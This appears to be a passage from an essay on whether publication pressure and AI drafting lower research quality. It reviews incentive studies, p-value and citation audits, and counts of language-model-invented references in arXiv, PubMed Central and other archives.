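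The share of saved time spent on checking can also mislead when comparing people. Someone who saves 20 hours and spends three of them checking has used 15% of the saving, while someone who saves four hours and spends one and a half checking has used 38%, despite checking for half as long. The figures also leave out scientists who checked so thoroughly that AI saved them no time, and who may be the most careful of all. Spending little time on checking doesn't necessarily mean carelessness either, because a short check can be enough. Running a program against known answers, for example, takes seconds.

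The survey also asked about research in general, so only some of the hours saved come from work on manuscripts. Scientists may check an analysis line by line but skim the literature review, or the reverse. Some will have overstated how much they check AI output, because they know they are supposed to do it.

Liao and colleagues' usage logs avoid flattering self-reports. The scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. Some of the other two thirds may also have been checked, since a scientist can open a cited paper or rerun code without telling ChatGPT. Some follow-ups, such as asking for a shorter paragraph, are revisions but not checks. Even when scientists ask the model to check a draft, its approval would be worth little given the tendency Bao and Evans (2026) describe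 in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. Experiments that plant errors and record whether people notice them measure checking more directly than surveys or logs.

### Pressure and AI in the same survey

Aiken argues that publish-or-perish incentives reward speed and volume, which makes AI tools attractive regardless of their effect on rigour. This is plausible, but testing it requires data from the same people on the pressure they face and whether they check AI output. Elsevier's survey comes close to providing this. In *How AI is transforming researchers’ daily work*, Evans (2026) reports that 68% of the survey's respondents said the pressure to publish had increased and only 45% felt they had enough time for research.

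These figures, together with the 58% who used AI, don't show whether overwork is leading researchers to use it. If 68% feel growing pressure and 58% use AI, the share doing both could be anywhere from 26% to 58%, and would be about 39% if the two were unrelated. Even a strong overlap would not show whether anyone checked the AI's output.

A better survey would ask about one particular paper, such as the last one the respondent submitted, including whether an author opened every cited work and whether anyone compared the numbers in the text with the output of the analysis. It would also record when the respondent's contract ended or whether a bonus depended on the paper, so that researchers wouldn't mistake the effects of a stressful month for those of a harsh promotion system. The British government has commissioned a first national survey of AI in research. According to RAND Europe's *AI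 in research*, it will cover how researchers use AI, what helps or hinders them and how policy can support responsible use. Adding questions about contracts and checking would make it much more useful on this point.

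## Comparisons between places and rules with different pressure

One can compare the rules researchers work under instead of asking them how much pressure they feel. These rules differ between countries, and governments sometimes change them, so one can check whether papers get worse where more depends on publishing. Most of these comparisons cover science in general rather than psychology. The rules were also not assigned at random, so a country with harsher rules may differ from others in many other ways.

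### Cash for papers

The bluntest way to raise the stakes is to pay researchers for each paper. Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011), in *Changing Incentives to Publish*, studied the records of the journal *Science*, which received 110,870 research papers between 2000 and 2009 and accepted 7.3% of them. They looked at 30 countries, 11 of which introduced policies in those years to make academics publish more in international journals:

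- China, South Korea and Turkey paid researchers cash bonuses. Korea's science ministry paid US$3,000 for a paper in a leading journal such as *Science*, and some Chinese institutes paid half a researcher's salary or more.
- Germany and Spain linked salaries or promotion to publications.
- Six countries, including Australia and Norway, linked part of universities' funding to publications.

Franzoni and colleagues compared each country's papers before and after its policy began, allowing for the worldwide trend and for the country's spending on university research.

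| Policy | Change in submissions | Change in published papers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | +46% | −2% (not significant) |
| Salary or promotion | +12% | +34% |
| University funding | +24% | +21% (not significant) |

Suppose a country used to submit 100 papers to *Science*, which accepted seven. With cash bonuses it would submit 146, and *Science* would still accept about seven, so the acceptance rate would fall from 7% to less than 5%. The bonuses apparently attracted papers that had little chance of acceptance. Submitting such a paper makes sense for the author, because with a 5% chance of acceptance, a $3,000 bonus makes a submission worth $150 on average, and a rejected author loses only some time. Editors and reviewers also have to spend time on it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) points out that the rejected manuscripts then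 go to other journals, where more editors and reviewers have to read them.

The rise in submissions is the strongest of these results, and remains clear even though it shrinks to 28% after a stricter adjustment for each country's total scientific output. The evidence on acceptance is weaker. Only three countries paid bonuses, one of them only from 2008, and the estimate for published papers is compatible with anything from a fall of almost half to a rise of three quarters. When Franzoni and colleagues also adjusted for international collaboration and the nationalities of the journal's editors, the fall in the acceptance rate was no longer statistically significant. They say they cannot test causality. One reader of the Scholarly Kitchen article objected that bonuses may only be a symptom of a deeper pressure to publish, which would have produced the extra submissions anyway.

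These records also show where researchers sent their papers, but not how carefully they did the research. A physicist offered a bonus might write the same paper as without one, but try *Science* first. In Germany and Spain, tying careers to publications coincided with more papers that met *Science*'s standards for publication, which is some evidence against the view that pressure always lowers standards.

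### Paying universities by the paper

In the mid-1990s Australia began distributing some university funding by a formula that included the number of publications. According to LabOnline's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*, each new paper was worth between $761 and $1,061 from 1995 to 2000. The formula gave little weight to the quality of the paper.

Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that Australia's share of the papers in a large international database had grown by 25% in a decade. Meanwhile, it had dropped from sixth to tenth out of 11 wealthy countries in citation impact, a measure of how often other researchers cite a country's papers. Butler blamed an evaluation culture in which the government and the universities handed out money by counting papers.

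The dates don't fit this explanation very well. Australia fell from sixth place to tenth between 1988 and 1993, before the new formula came in, so the formula can't have caused that fall. However, universities may have been counting papers informally by then, and Butler noted that the gap between Australia and ninth place kept widening afterwards.

Average citations are also a poor guide to whether research has got worse. If a country publishes 100 papers with an average of 10 citations, and then adds 25 minor papers with 5 citations each, its average falls to 9, even though the original papers are as good as before and total citations have risen from 1,000 to 1,125.

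Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected Butler's claim that Australia had published more papers with less impact. The longer series helps because five years of rankings can't distinguish a lasting decline from a temporary dip. Researchers then disagreed about Norway, whose formula takes the quality of publications into account. Some had concluded that it worked better than Australia's, but *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* argued that their own evidence contradicted this. Australia is therefore weak evidence that counting papers makes research worse, though somewhat better evidence that it increases output, since Butler noted that output grew when people expected it to fall.

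### Positive results in productive states

Fanelli (2010), in *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?*, looked for evidence that researchers bend their results, which citations and acceptance rates can't show. The study used a random sample of 1,316 papers from 2000 to 2007 that tested a hypothesis and had a corresponding author in the United States. Fanelli recorded whether each paper supported its hypothesis, without looking at the author's address, and then compared the results across states with different numbers of papers per academic with a doctorate. If competition encourages bias, papers from states with higher output per academic should report positive results more often.

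Papers from states where academics published more were more likely to report positive results. After adjustment for research spending and type of study, one more paper per academic multiplied the odds of a positive result by 13. A whole extra paper per person is a big difference between states. An extra tenth of a paper would raise the share of positive results from 82%, the average across states, to about 86%. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 2 to 87. Among the 20 disciplines in the sample, psychology and psychiatry had the highest odds of a positive result, more than five times those of space science.

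Fanelli's main worry was that productive states have better universities, whose researchers may choose better hypotheses and test them more skilfully. Fanelli doubted that this explained everything, because better-funded states did not report more positive results. In some states, 95% to 100% of results were positive, which is too high for honest research with ordinary statistical power. These are reasonable arguments for bias somewhere in the system, but they don't show that pressure caused it.

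Positive results could also lead to more publications, rather than the other way around. For example, two researchers might each run ten studies in a field where journals publish every positive result and half of the negative ones. One gets eight positive results and publishes nine papers, 89% of them positive. The other gets five and publishes seven or eight papers, about 67% of them positive. The researcher who publishes more also has a higher share of positive results, even though both were under the same pressure.

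### Retractions and fraud

The pattern reversed five years later, when Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015) applied a similar measure to individual researchers in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*. They studied 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011, comparing each with the papers printed just before and after it in the same issue so that differences between journals, fields and years could not distort the result. They also studied 2,226 corrected papers. They treated corrections as a sign of integrity because authors often volunteer them, whereas retractions usually follow misconduct.

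Most of their tests did not support the pressure hypothesis. Authors with many papers or citations were less likely to have a retracted paper, and highly cited authors were more likely to have a corrected one. Retractions were no more common in countries that tie careers or university funding to publications. They were more common in China, South Korea and Turkey, the three countries with cash bonuses for publishing, but this difference was significant in only one of the two main analyses. Risk was higher for early-career researchers and lower for researchers in countries with policies for handling misconduct.

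Fanelli and colleagues concluded that their results largely contradicted the belief that pressure to publish drives misconduct. That conclusion is too strong, because a researcher's output is a poor measure of pressure. Someone with three papers and a contract about to end is under more pressure to publish than someone with 75 papers, who probably has a permanent job. Pressure could explain the higher risk early in a career, but so could inexperience. Output is also a poor measure of pressure in Fanelli's comparison of US states, which treated high output as a sign of high pressure and reached the opposite conclusion.

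Retractions are also an incomplete record of fraud, because a paper is retracted only if somebody notices a problem and a journal acts. Direct inspections suggest that 1% to 4% of biomedical papers contain problematic image manipulations, according to *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis*, and journals retract far fewer papers than that. Fanelli and colleagues acknowledge that junior researchers may be less able to defend themselves against accusations, and that there are too few countries of each type to separate the effect of bonuses from the effects of culture or misconduct policies.

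Authors with several retractions, such as the fraudster Diederik Stapel, are an exception to the general pattern because they tended to be extremely productive. But inventing data is a quick way to produce papers, so their high output may be a result of the fraud rather than a sign of the pressure behind it.

In 2017 Fanelli and other colleagues looked for bias instead of fraud and found that pressure predicted it poorly too. *Are Effect Sizes in Emotional Intelligence Field Declining?* lists their tests, which included checking whether small studies report larger effects, whether effects shrink over time, and whether American studies report larger effects than others. *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?* reports that surveys support the idea that pressure increases misconduct, but analyses of published papers have repeatedly failed to find the expected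 correlations.

### Racing for protein structures

The most convincing comparison comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, chose this field because researchers deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a shared database that scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data. These scores gave Hill and Stein an objective measure of quality. The database also records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the structure, so they could calculate the time between the two, which covers much of the work.

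They reasoned that teams would rush the most promising proteins, because scientists compete hardest over those. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, they found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal.

Hill and Stein measured how promising a protein was by predicting how many citations its structure would attract, using only facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. Structures at the 90th percentile of promise were about 60% more likely than those at the 10th to involve a race between teams. University and company scientists finished the more promising structures two and a half months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

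Promising proteins may be harder to work on, which could explain the gap in quality between promising and unpromising structures. Hill and Stein therefore adjusted for protein size, since large proteins are harder to crystallise and model. Size strongly predicted quality, but adjusting for it reduced the gap by only a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists were drawn to fashionable proteins. This reduced the gap to about 0.5 standard deviations.

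Their best evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams have much less reason to race, and only 19% of their structures ever appear in a journal article, compared with 83% for other scientists. If promising proteins are harder to map for some unmeasured reason, the structural-genomics groups should struggle with them too.

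| Who solved the structure | Change in quality from unpromising to promising proteins, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| University and company scientists | −0.65 |
| Structural-genomics groups | −0.26 |
| Difference | −0.39 |

Subtracting the structural-genomics figure removes the effect of any difficulty both groups share. It leaves a drop in quality of about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. They think this is probably an underestimate, because the structural-genomics groups may also care a little about racing. For unpromising proteins, where there is little reason to race, the two groups produced work of similar quality.

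This comparison assumes that hidden difficulty affects both groups equally. It may not, since structural-genomics groups tended to work on smaller and simpler proteins. If they avoided the most difficult of the promising proteins, difficulty would explain part of the 0.4 figure. This is less likely because adjusting for protein size barely changed the figure.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment, asking scientists to imagine that they had preliminary results for a project. They told some that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that this was very unlikely. Among 309 structural biologists, those with a rival expected to submit a paper after 11 months and those without one after 17. The scientists also said which of six checks they would do before submitting:

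- repeating the key experiments
- running additional experiments
- reviewing the code
- reviewing the analysis
- reviewing the literature
- proofreading the manuscript

Those with a rival scored 3.4% lower on this whole list, and between 5% and 10% lower on the two items that involved more experiments.

Hill and Stein later put the same questions to scientists in other fields, for a total of 8,237 responses. In every field, including social psychology, people expected to finish sooner if they had a rival, and in most fields they planned fewer checks. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and nobody had to hurry in practice, so the numbers are only a rough guide to behaviour. The effect on checking may be larger than it looks, because it is embarrassing to admit that one would skip checks.

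Rivalry differs somewhat from publication pressure. A scientist with a permanent job can still race for glory, and many psychologists who need papers have no competitor testing the same hypothesis. But the structural-genomics comparison comes close to testing the effect of publication pressure, because those teams differ from university labs mainly in how much they depend on publishing. The lower-quality structures also aren't necessarily false. A blurry structure may be good enough to show what a protein does, though not to design a drug. Other teams later replaced many of the poor structures with better ones, which recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. They usually had to start from scratch, and Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

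### Accepting papers before the results

Psychology has also experimented with incentives through the Registered Report, which changes what journals reward rather than how much researchers need to publish. The journal promises to publish the article whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan its reviewers approved. *Practical routes to preregistration* says that the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and that more than 300 journals now offer it.

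In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) checked whether the first hypothesis was supported in 71 Registered Reports in psychology and 152 ordinary articles. It was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. The latter figure is almost the same as the share of positive results Sterling counted in 1959. Scheel and colleagues suggest that a plausible reason for the lower share in Registered Reports is less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both.

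However, authors choose whether to use the format. They may use it for hypotheses that could easily turn out to be wrong, because guaranteed publication helps most there, and send safer ones to ordinary journals. They may also use it to replicate findings they already doubt. Either choice would lower the share of positive results even if the format did nothing to prevent bias.

This objection can explain the 44% but not the 96%. If studies have 90% power and a false-positive rate of 5%, then 44% of results will be positive when about 46% of the hypotheses are true, which is plausible. For 96% of results to be positive, studies would need at least 96% power even if every hypothesis were true, and typical psychology experiments had much lower power. Most of the excess in ordinary articles must therefore come from selective publication, p-hacking or hypotheses written after the results were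 known, even if researchers save a different kind of hypothesis for Registered Reports.

Other comparisons have found smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* describes two that looked at preregistered studies in general, whose authors filed a plan in advance. In one, 64% of preregistered articles had positive results, compared with 79% of other articles. In the other, the figures were 48% and 66%. Most journals can still reject a preregistered study because its results are dull, so preregistration should lower the share of positive results less than a promise to publish does. The figures for ordinary articles also range from 66% to 96%, which suggests that the size of the gap depends on how researchers pick the articles and what they count as positive.

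*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) paired each of 170 Registered Reports with two similar ordinary articles and again found that fewer hypotheses were supported in the Registered Reports. Researchers who wrote the two kinds of article differed little in their demographics, so the gap probably doesn't arise because, say, only senior researchers can risk publishing negative results. O'Mahony still considers it unproven that the format causes the gap, since similar people can choose different formats for different ideas.

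The ideas in Registered Reports seem about as original as those in ordinary articles. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared Registered Reports with ordinary articles on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports as more rigorous and equally novel and creative. If authors were saving their boldest hypotheses for Registered Reports, the novelty ratings might have been higher, though it is hard to judge how risky a hypothesis was after reading the result.

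Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe how in the 1970s the *European Journal of Parapsychology* began reviewing some studies before data collection, decades before *Cortex* did. They compared these with the journal's other studies over 17 years and found circumstantial evidence that early review had reduced questionable research methods. The comparison is useful because, if psychic powers don't exist, every hypothesis about them is equally false, so authors could not have created a difference by keeping the likelier ones out of early review.

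A psychologist who writes a Registered Report may need a publication just as badly as anyone else, and the early promise to publish is one of the attractions. Researchers can therefore report far fewer positive results without being under any less pressure. O'Mahony found that articles with more positive findings attracted more citations in both formats, so Registered Reports don't remove every reward for positive findings. But they remove the one that matters most to someone who needs a paper, because publication doesn't depend on the results.

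### Which outcomes go with pressure

Pressure is most clearly linked to volume and haste. Cash bonuses were associated with many more submissions, and the protein study comes closest to showing that competition causes researchers to finish early and do worse work. How much competition hastens work in psychology is unknown, because rivals there can seldom race for the same answer.

Bias seems to depend more on which results journals will print than on how much researchers need papers. The US state comparison is weak evidence against this because its results are easy to explain in other ways. Pressure probably makes journals' preference for positive results more harmful, because researchers who need a paper have more reason to produce positive results. But without that preference, they would gain little from p-hacking.

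The evidence does not link fraud to ordinary career pressure, and the weak evidence linking it to cash bonuses comes from only three countries. Better measures could change this conclusion, since nobody has compared the retraction rates of researchers who were about to lose their jobs with those of similar colleagues who were not.

Submitting an unchecked AI draft is more like rushing work or producing many papers than like p-hacking or inventing data, so the studies of *Science* and of protein structures are the most relevant here. They make it plausible that higher stakes would lead to more unchecked drafts. But their data end in 2009 and 2018, before language models could write a paper. Only newer comparisons, such as one of incentives and AI writing at business schools, can test this directly.

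## Audits of published papers for errors nobody caught

Published papers contain errors that someone could have caught by checking, such as a p-value that contradicts the numbers beside it or a citation to an article that doesn't exist. Researchers can now use software to search millions of papers for these errors. Unlike a survey, such an audit doesn't depend on honest answers, but it finds only the errors the software can recognise. To judge what AI drafting has changed, researchers also need to know how careless authors were before it.

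### Numbers that contradict each other

Psychology articles usually report a significance test with a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and the p-value. The test statistic and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so anyone can recalculate it without seeing the data. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) recalculated p-values with a free program called statcheck. They ran it on 30,717 articles from eight journals, and it found 258,105 readable tests in 16,695 of them.

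Statcheck allows for rounding. If an article reports t(28) = 2.0 and p < 0.05, the recalculated p-value is 0.055, which looks like an error. But the unrounded statistic could have been anything from 1.95 to 2.05, and 2.05 gives a p-value of 0.0498, so the program accepts the result.

Of the articles with readable tests, 49.6% contained at least one p-value that didn't match its own test statistic, and 12.9% contained a serious mismatch, meaning one that moved a result across the 0.05 threshold. Only 9.7% of individual p-values were inconsistent, and 1.4% were seriously so. But the median article had 11 tests, and if each had a 1.4% chance of a serious mismatch, about 14% of such articles would contain one. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* reports higher figures for a smaller sample from six journals, with some inconsistency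 in 63.0% of articles and a serious one in 20.5%.

Nuijten and colleagues compared Statcheck with a manual check of 49 articles. Statcheck flagged too many small inconsistencies (7.2% of p-values, against 4.3% by hand), mostly because it treats "p = .000" as an error. The rates of serious mismatches were nearly the same, at 1.0% for Statcheck and 0.9% by hand. But Statcheck can't identify which of the three numbers is wrong. An author who types F = 1.203 instead of 12.03 creates a serious mismatch even if the conclusion is correct. The 12.9% is therefore the share of articles where a conclusion may have been wrong.

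The errors more often favored significant results. Of the p-values reported as significant, 1.56% should have been non-significant, while 0.97% of those reported as non-significant should have been significant. Some authors may have rounded p-values down on purpose, as 22% of the psychologists in the 2012 survey of questionable practices admitted doing. Others may have rechecked only disappointing results. Authors may also have erred equally often in both directions, with journals then picking the papers whose errors had produced a significant result.

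These errors did not become more common between 1985 and 2013, and if anything they declined. They also don't follow the pattern of failed replications. Social psychology's leading journal had one of the lowest error rates per p-value (9.0%), yet findings in social psychology replicated half as often as those in cognitive psychology. Statcheck detects only careless reporting, which is evidently a separate problem from weak research. All of these articles were published before language models could write papers, and all had passed peer review, so neither authors nor reviewers had reliably checked that the numbers agreed.

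### Citations copied without reading

When the same misprint appears in several papers' reference lists, it suggests copying, because two authors are unlikely to mistype a page number in exactly the same way by accident. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to estimate how many people consult the papers they cite. They chose a famous physics paper from 1973 with 4,300 citations, 196 of which contained a misprint. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

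If the 45 people who introduced a new misprint had all looked at the original, and the other 151 had copied, then 45/196, or 23%, of these citers consulted it. But people who copy can also add misprints of their own. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore modelled a chain of citers who each find the reference in an earlier paper. Each consults the original with probability R, and otherwise copies the reference along with any error in it. The result is

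R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

where D is the number of distinct misprints, T the total number of misprints and N the number of citations. For the 1973 paper R is 0.22, and it falls to 0.17 if the model starts from a correct first citation.

In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a follow-up on twelve well-known physics papers, Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that authors had copied about 70–90% of citations from other reference lists. They also answered some objections. A few misprints are more likely than others, but even one with a 1 in 50 chance should have appeared about four times among the 196 misprints, whereas one appeared 78 times. Allowing for authors who repeated their own errors in later papers raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. Of the 88 misprints they looked up, the citation database had introduced 16.

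The weak point is the inference that someone who copied a citation never read the paper. A physicist may have read a famous paper as a student and later copied its page number from the nearest reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they can't rigorously rule this out. Copying may also be more common for famous papers than for obscure ones, because people know the famous papers' contents from textbooks. In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), only 11% of respondents admitted citing papers they had taken from another paper's reference list and never read. The true share of unread citations is probably well below 70–90%, although people have reasons to deny the habit.

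Citations to non-existent works are older than language models. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources were "occasionally even imaginary". Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, traced a non-existent article that nearly 400 publications had cited. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) explains that the publisher Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. Harzing blames sloppy writing, sloppy quality control and possibly a software bug for its spread.

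A copied reference usually leads to a real work, but that work may not support the claim. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that checked about 32,000 statements in medical papers against their cited sources. The statement was inaccurate in some way in 16.9% of cases and seriously misrepresented the source in 8.0%. In one serious case, authors made a strong claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

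Researchers still often repeat an older figure of one in four, which matches the 25.4% that Jergas and Baethge (2015) reported in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*. The drop to 16.9% comes from a newer way of counting, which gives 17.0% for the older studies. Baethge and Jergas found no trend in the error rate over nearly four decades. Psychology may do about as badly as medicine. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) mentions a sample of psychology citations in which 9.5% were outright wrong.

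Many authors were therefore already citing works they hadn't opened, or had only skimmed, before AI drafting. Nobody could see this from their reference lists, because a reference copied from a colleague's paper nearly always led to a work that existed. Language models sometimes supply references to works that don't exist, which a computer can detect.

### 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest search for invented references. It covers 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three hold mainly preprints or working papers: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds mostly peer-reviewed biomedical articles, and the search used a 10% sample of them.

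They looked only for titles that don't exist, in several steps:

1. A program compared each title with an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a match for 95.1% of references.
2. A language model removed references to things that weren't academic works, such as web pages, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The program extracted the remaining titles again, because it had misread some of them, and a second search left 1.54% unmatched.
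4. A search of Google Scholar removed titles that it listed or that several papers had cited.

Some real works still went unmatched because they were obscure or badly formatted. To account for these, Zhao and colleagues used the unmatched rate from before language models came into wide use as a baseline and treated any excess as invented references. That rate had been fairly stable until late 2022. For example, if it rose from 1.0% to 1.4% of references, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented, without identifying which ones.

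| Archive | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month | Earlier papers by last author, compared with similar papers' authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 62% fewer |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 63% fewer |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 73% fewer |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 27% fewer |

They estimate 146,932 invented references in the four archives for the whole of 2025. Their rates run only to August, so they projected the remaining months by assuming the trend would continue. Nearly two thirds of the August total was in PubMed Central, so the problem is not confined to preprints. SSRN had by far the highest rate, about one reference in 52.

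Subtracting a baseline keeps real but obscure works, such as a little-known Portuguese monograph, from inflating the estimate of made-up references, but it assumes that nothing else has changed since 2022. If recent papers cite more new works that the databases haven't indexed yet, some of the excess would be real publications, though the search of Google Scholar should have caught many of those. The method also undercounts made-up references because it misses those that pair a real title with invented authors or an invented journal.

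The link between invented references and AI writing is fairly good evidence that language models caused most of the rise. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers showed the same pattern. Researchers started using models to polish text in early 2023, but the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came later because it was driven by newer tools that search for sources and write citations.

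#### Few per paper, many papers

Zhao and colleagues found that most invented references are scattered across many papers, rather than concentrated in a few that a model wrote from start to finish. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half of their references unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. The typical affected paper has one or two invented references in a mostly genuine list, as one would expect if authors accept some of a model's suggestions without looking them up.

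They conclude that this refutes the idea of a few bad apples. It does rule out a few bad papers, but a small number of people who each write many papers could still produce a thin spread across papers. Their data partly support that possibility. Authors with invented references had published much less than comparable authors before 2023, but had nearly caught up by 2025. These authors' output grew about three times as much as the comparison group's on SSRN, and about twice as much on arXiv.

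Some of these people are probably using AI to flood the archives, but the growth figures also include the normal rise in output early in a career. The comparison group consists of people who published in the same field at the same time, but they may be at a different career stage. A researcher who finished a doctorate in 2022 would have few earlier papers and a fast-growing output even without AI.

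Papers with one author or a small team also had more invented references. This may be because larger teams have more chances to notice a fake. If each author had an independent one-in-five chance of noticing one, it would get past a single author 80% of the time and a team of five 33% of the time.

#### From preprint to journal

Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. The journal versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references. If some of these were real works missing from the databases, the figure is a little too high, because nobody had a reason to remove real references. Even so, authors, reviewers, editors and copy editors removed few of the fakes.

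Moderators at arXiv did somewhat better, although they did not check reference lists systematically. The rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high among 30,981 rejected manuscripts as among accepted ones, presumably because the moderators were reacting to other faults in the same papers. An estimated 78.8% of the invented references still passed moderation.

The 10% of journals with the highest impact had markedly fewer invented references, and the lowest 10% had markedly more. Among the rest, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear relation to impact.

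### A smaller count in *The Lancet*

Also in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported a much smaller number in a letter in *The Lancet*. They searched 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, from January 2023 to February 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), they found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 papers.

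News reports of this audit often mix two units. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives both:

| Period | Papers with at least one fake reference | Fake references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (end of year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

One paper in 277, or about 36 per 10,000, contained at least one fake reference. Those 36 papers contained 56.9 fake references, an average of 1.6 each. The much-repeated "12-fold" increase refers to the number of fake references, while the share of papers with at least one grew about tenfold.

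Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample averaged about 51 references, so their rate of 0.27% of references comes to about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. That is more than 25 times the figure from Topaz's team for the end of 2025. Both teams studied the same archive, so the difference must come mainly from how they counted.

Much of the difference probably comes from which references each team examined. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) notes that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number the database gives each article, and excluded the other 23%. An article that doesn't exist has no identifier, so an invented reference can have one only if a person or software attached a different article's identifier. A reader of Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026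 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued in a comment that the most blatant fakes were therefore probably among the excluded references. The same reader had found a materials-science article, outside the audit's scope, with at least nine apparently invented references, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

Topaz's team used a stricter test. They compared each reference with the record for its identifier, filtered out likely formatting errors, and called it fabricated only if they couldn't find it in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. In a validation sample, 91% of the references the system called fabricated really were. Practical Neurology reports that the team didn't estimate how many fakes the system missed, so their count of 4,046 is best understood as a minimum, even though it includes some false alarms. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is a better guide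 to the total, though less certain for any one paper.

Like Zhao and colleagues, Topaz's team found that fake references rose most steeply from mid-2024 and were spread thinly, with one or two in 91% of the affected papers. Topaz's team attributes the timing to publication delay, since authors began using language models in late 2022 and 2023, and a biomedical paper takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Publication delay can't be the main reason, because Zhao and colleagues saw the same lag in preprints, which appear almost immediately. They attribute the rise to a change in what the tools do, which fits both preprints and journal papers.

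Some of the papers look more like fraud than carelessness. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core authors of 11 papers in 2025 that together contained 15 fake references. The subjects included gene-editing diagnostics, nanovaccines and gut bacteria, a range that is unlikely for one research group and typical of a paper mill. In another paper, on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fake, each attributed to real urologists.

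Review articles, which summarise earlier research, had 16.7 fake references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Their authors weren't necessarily more careless, because reviews have longer reference lists and would contain more fakes per paper even at the same rate per reference.

Few readers or editors seem to have noticed these problems. At the time of the audit, publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4% of the affected papers.

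### The fake reference in Topaz's own paper

Topaz started the audit after nearly publishing an invented reference. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026) includes an interview in which Topaz describes using an AI chat tool to polish a commentary for a journal. Knowing that these tools invent sources, Topaz checked all the references. After several revisions and further checks, the journal's editor asked about one citation. The tool had inserted a reference to a work that didn't exist.

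According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the reference had also passed several layers of peer review. "I was mortified," Topaz said, "because I've been studying AI for the past 15 years."

A language model that polishes a paragraph can also change what it cites, even though polishing seems like the safest use of the tool because the author has already written the text and chosen the sources. Checking the references covers only the version the author had at the time. Topaz doesn't say whether the fake reference was added after the last check or was already there. In either case, the remedy is to compare the final reference list with the works themselves just before submission, a step that is easy to skip for an author who remembers an earlier check.

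This case also shows that the usual judgment of people whose papers contain invented references can be wrong. Topaz was experienced, knew the risk and had tried to prevent it. Much of Topaz's commentary would have been an exception to the claim, made by one commenter at Retraction Watch, that fabricated citations are "black and white evidence" that the authors neither read the cited material nor wrote the paper.

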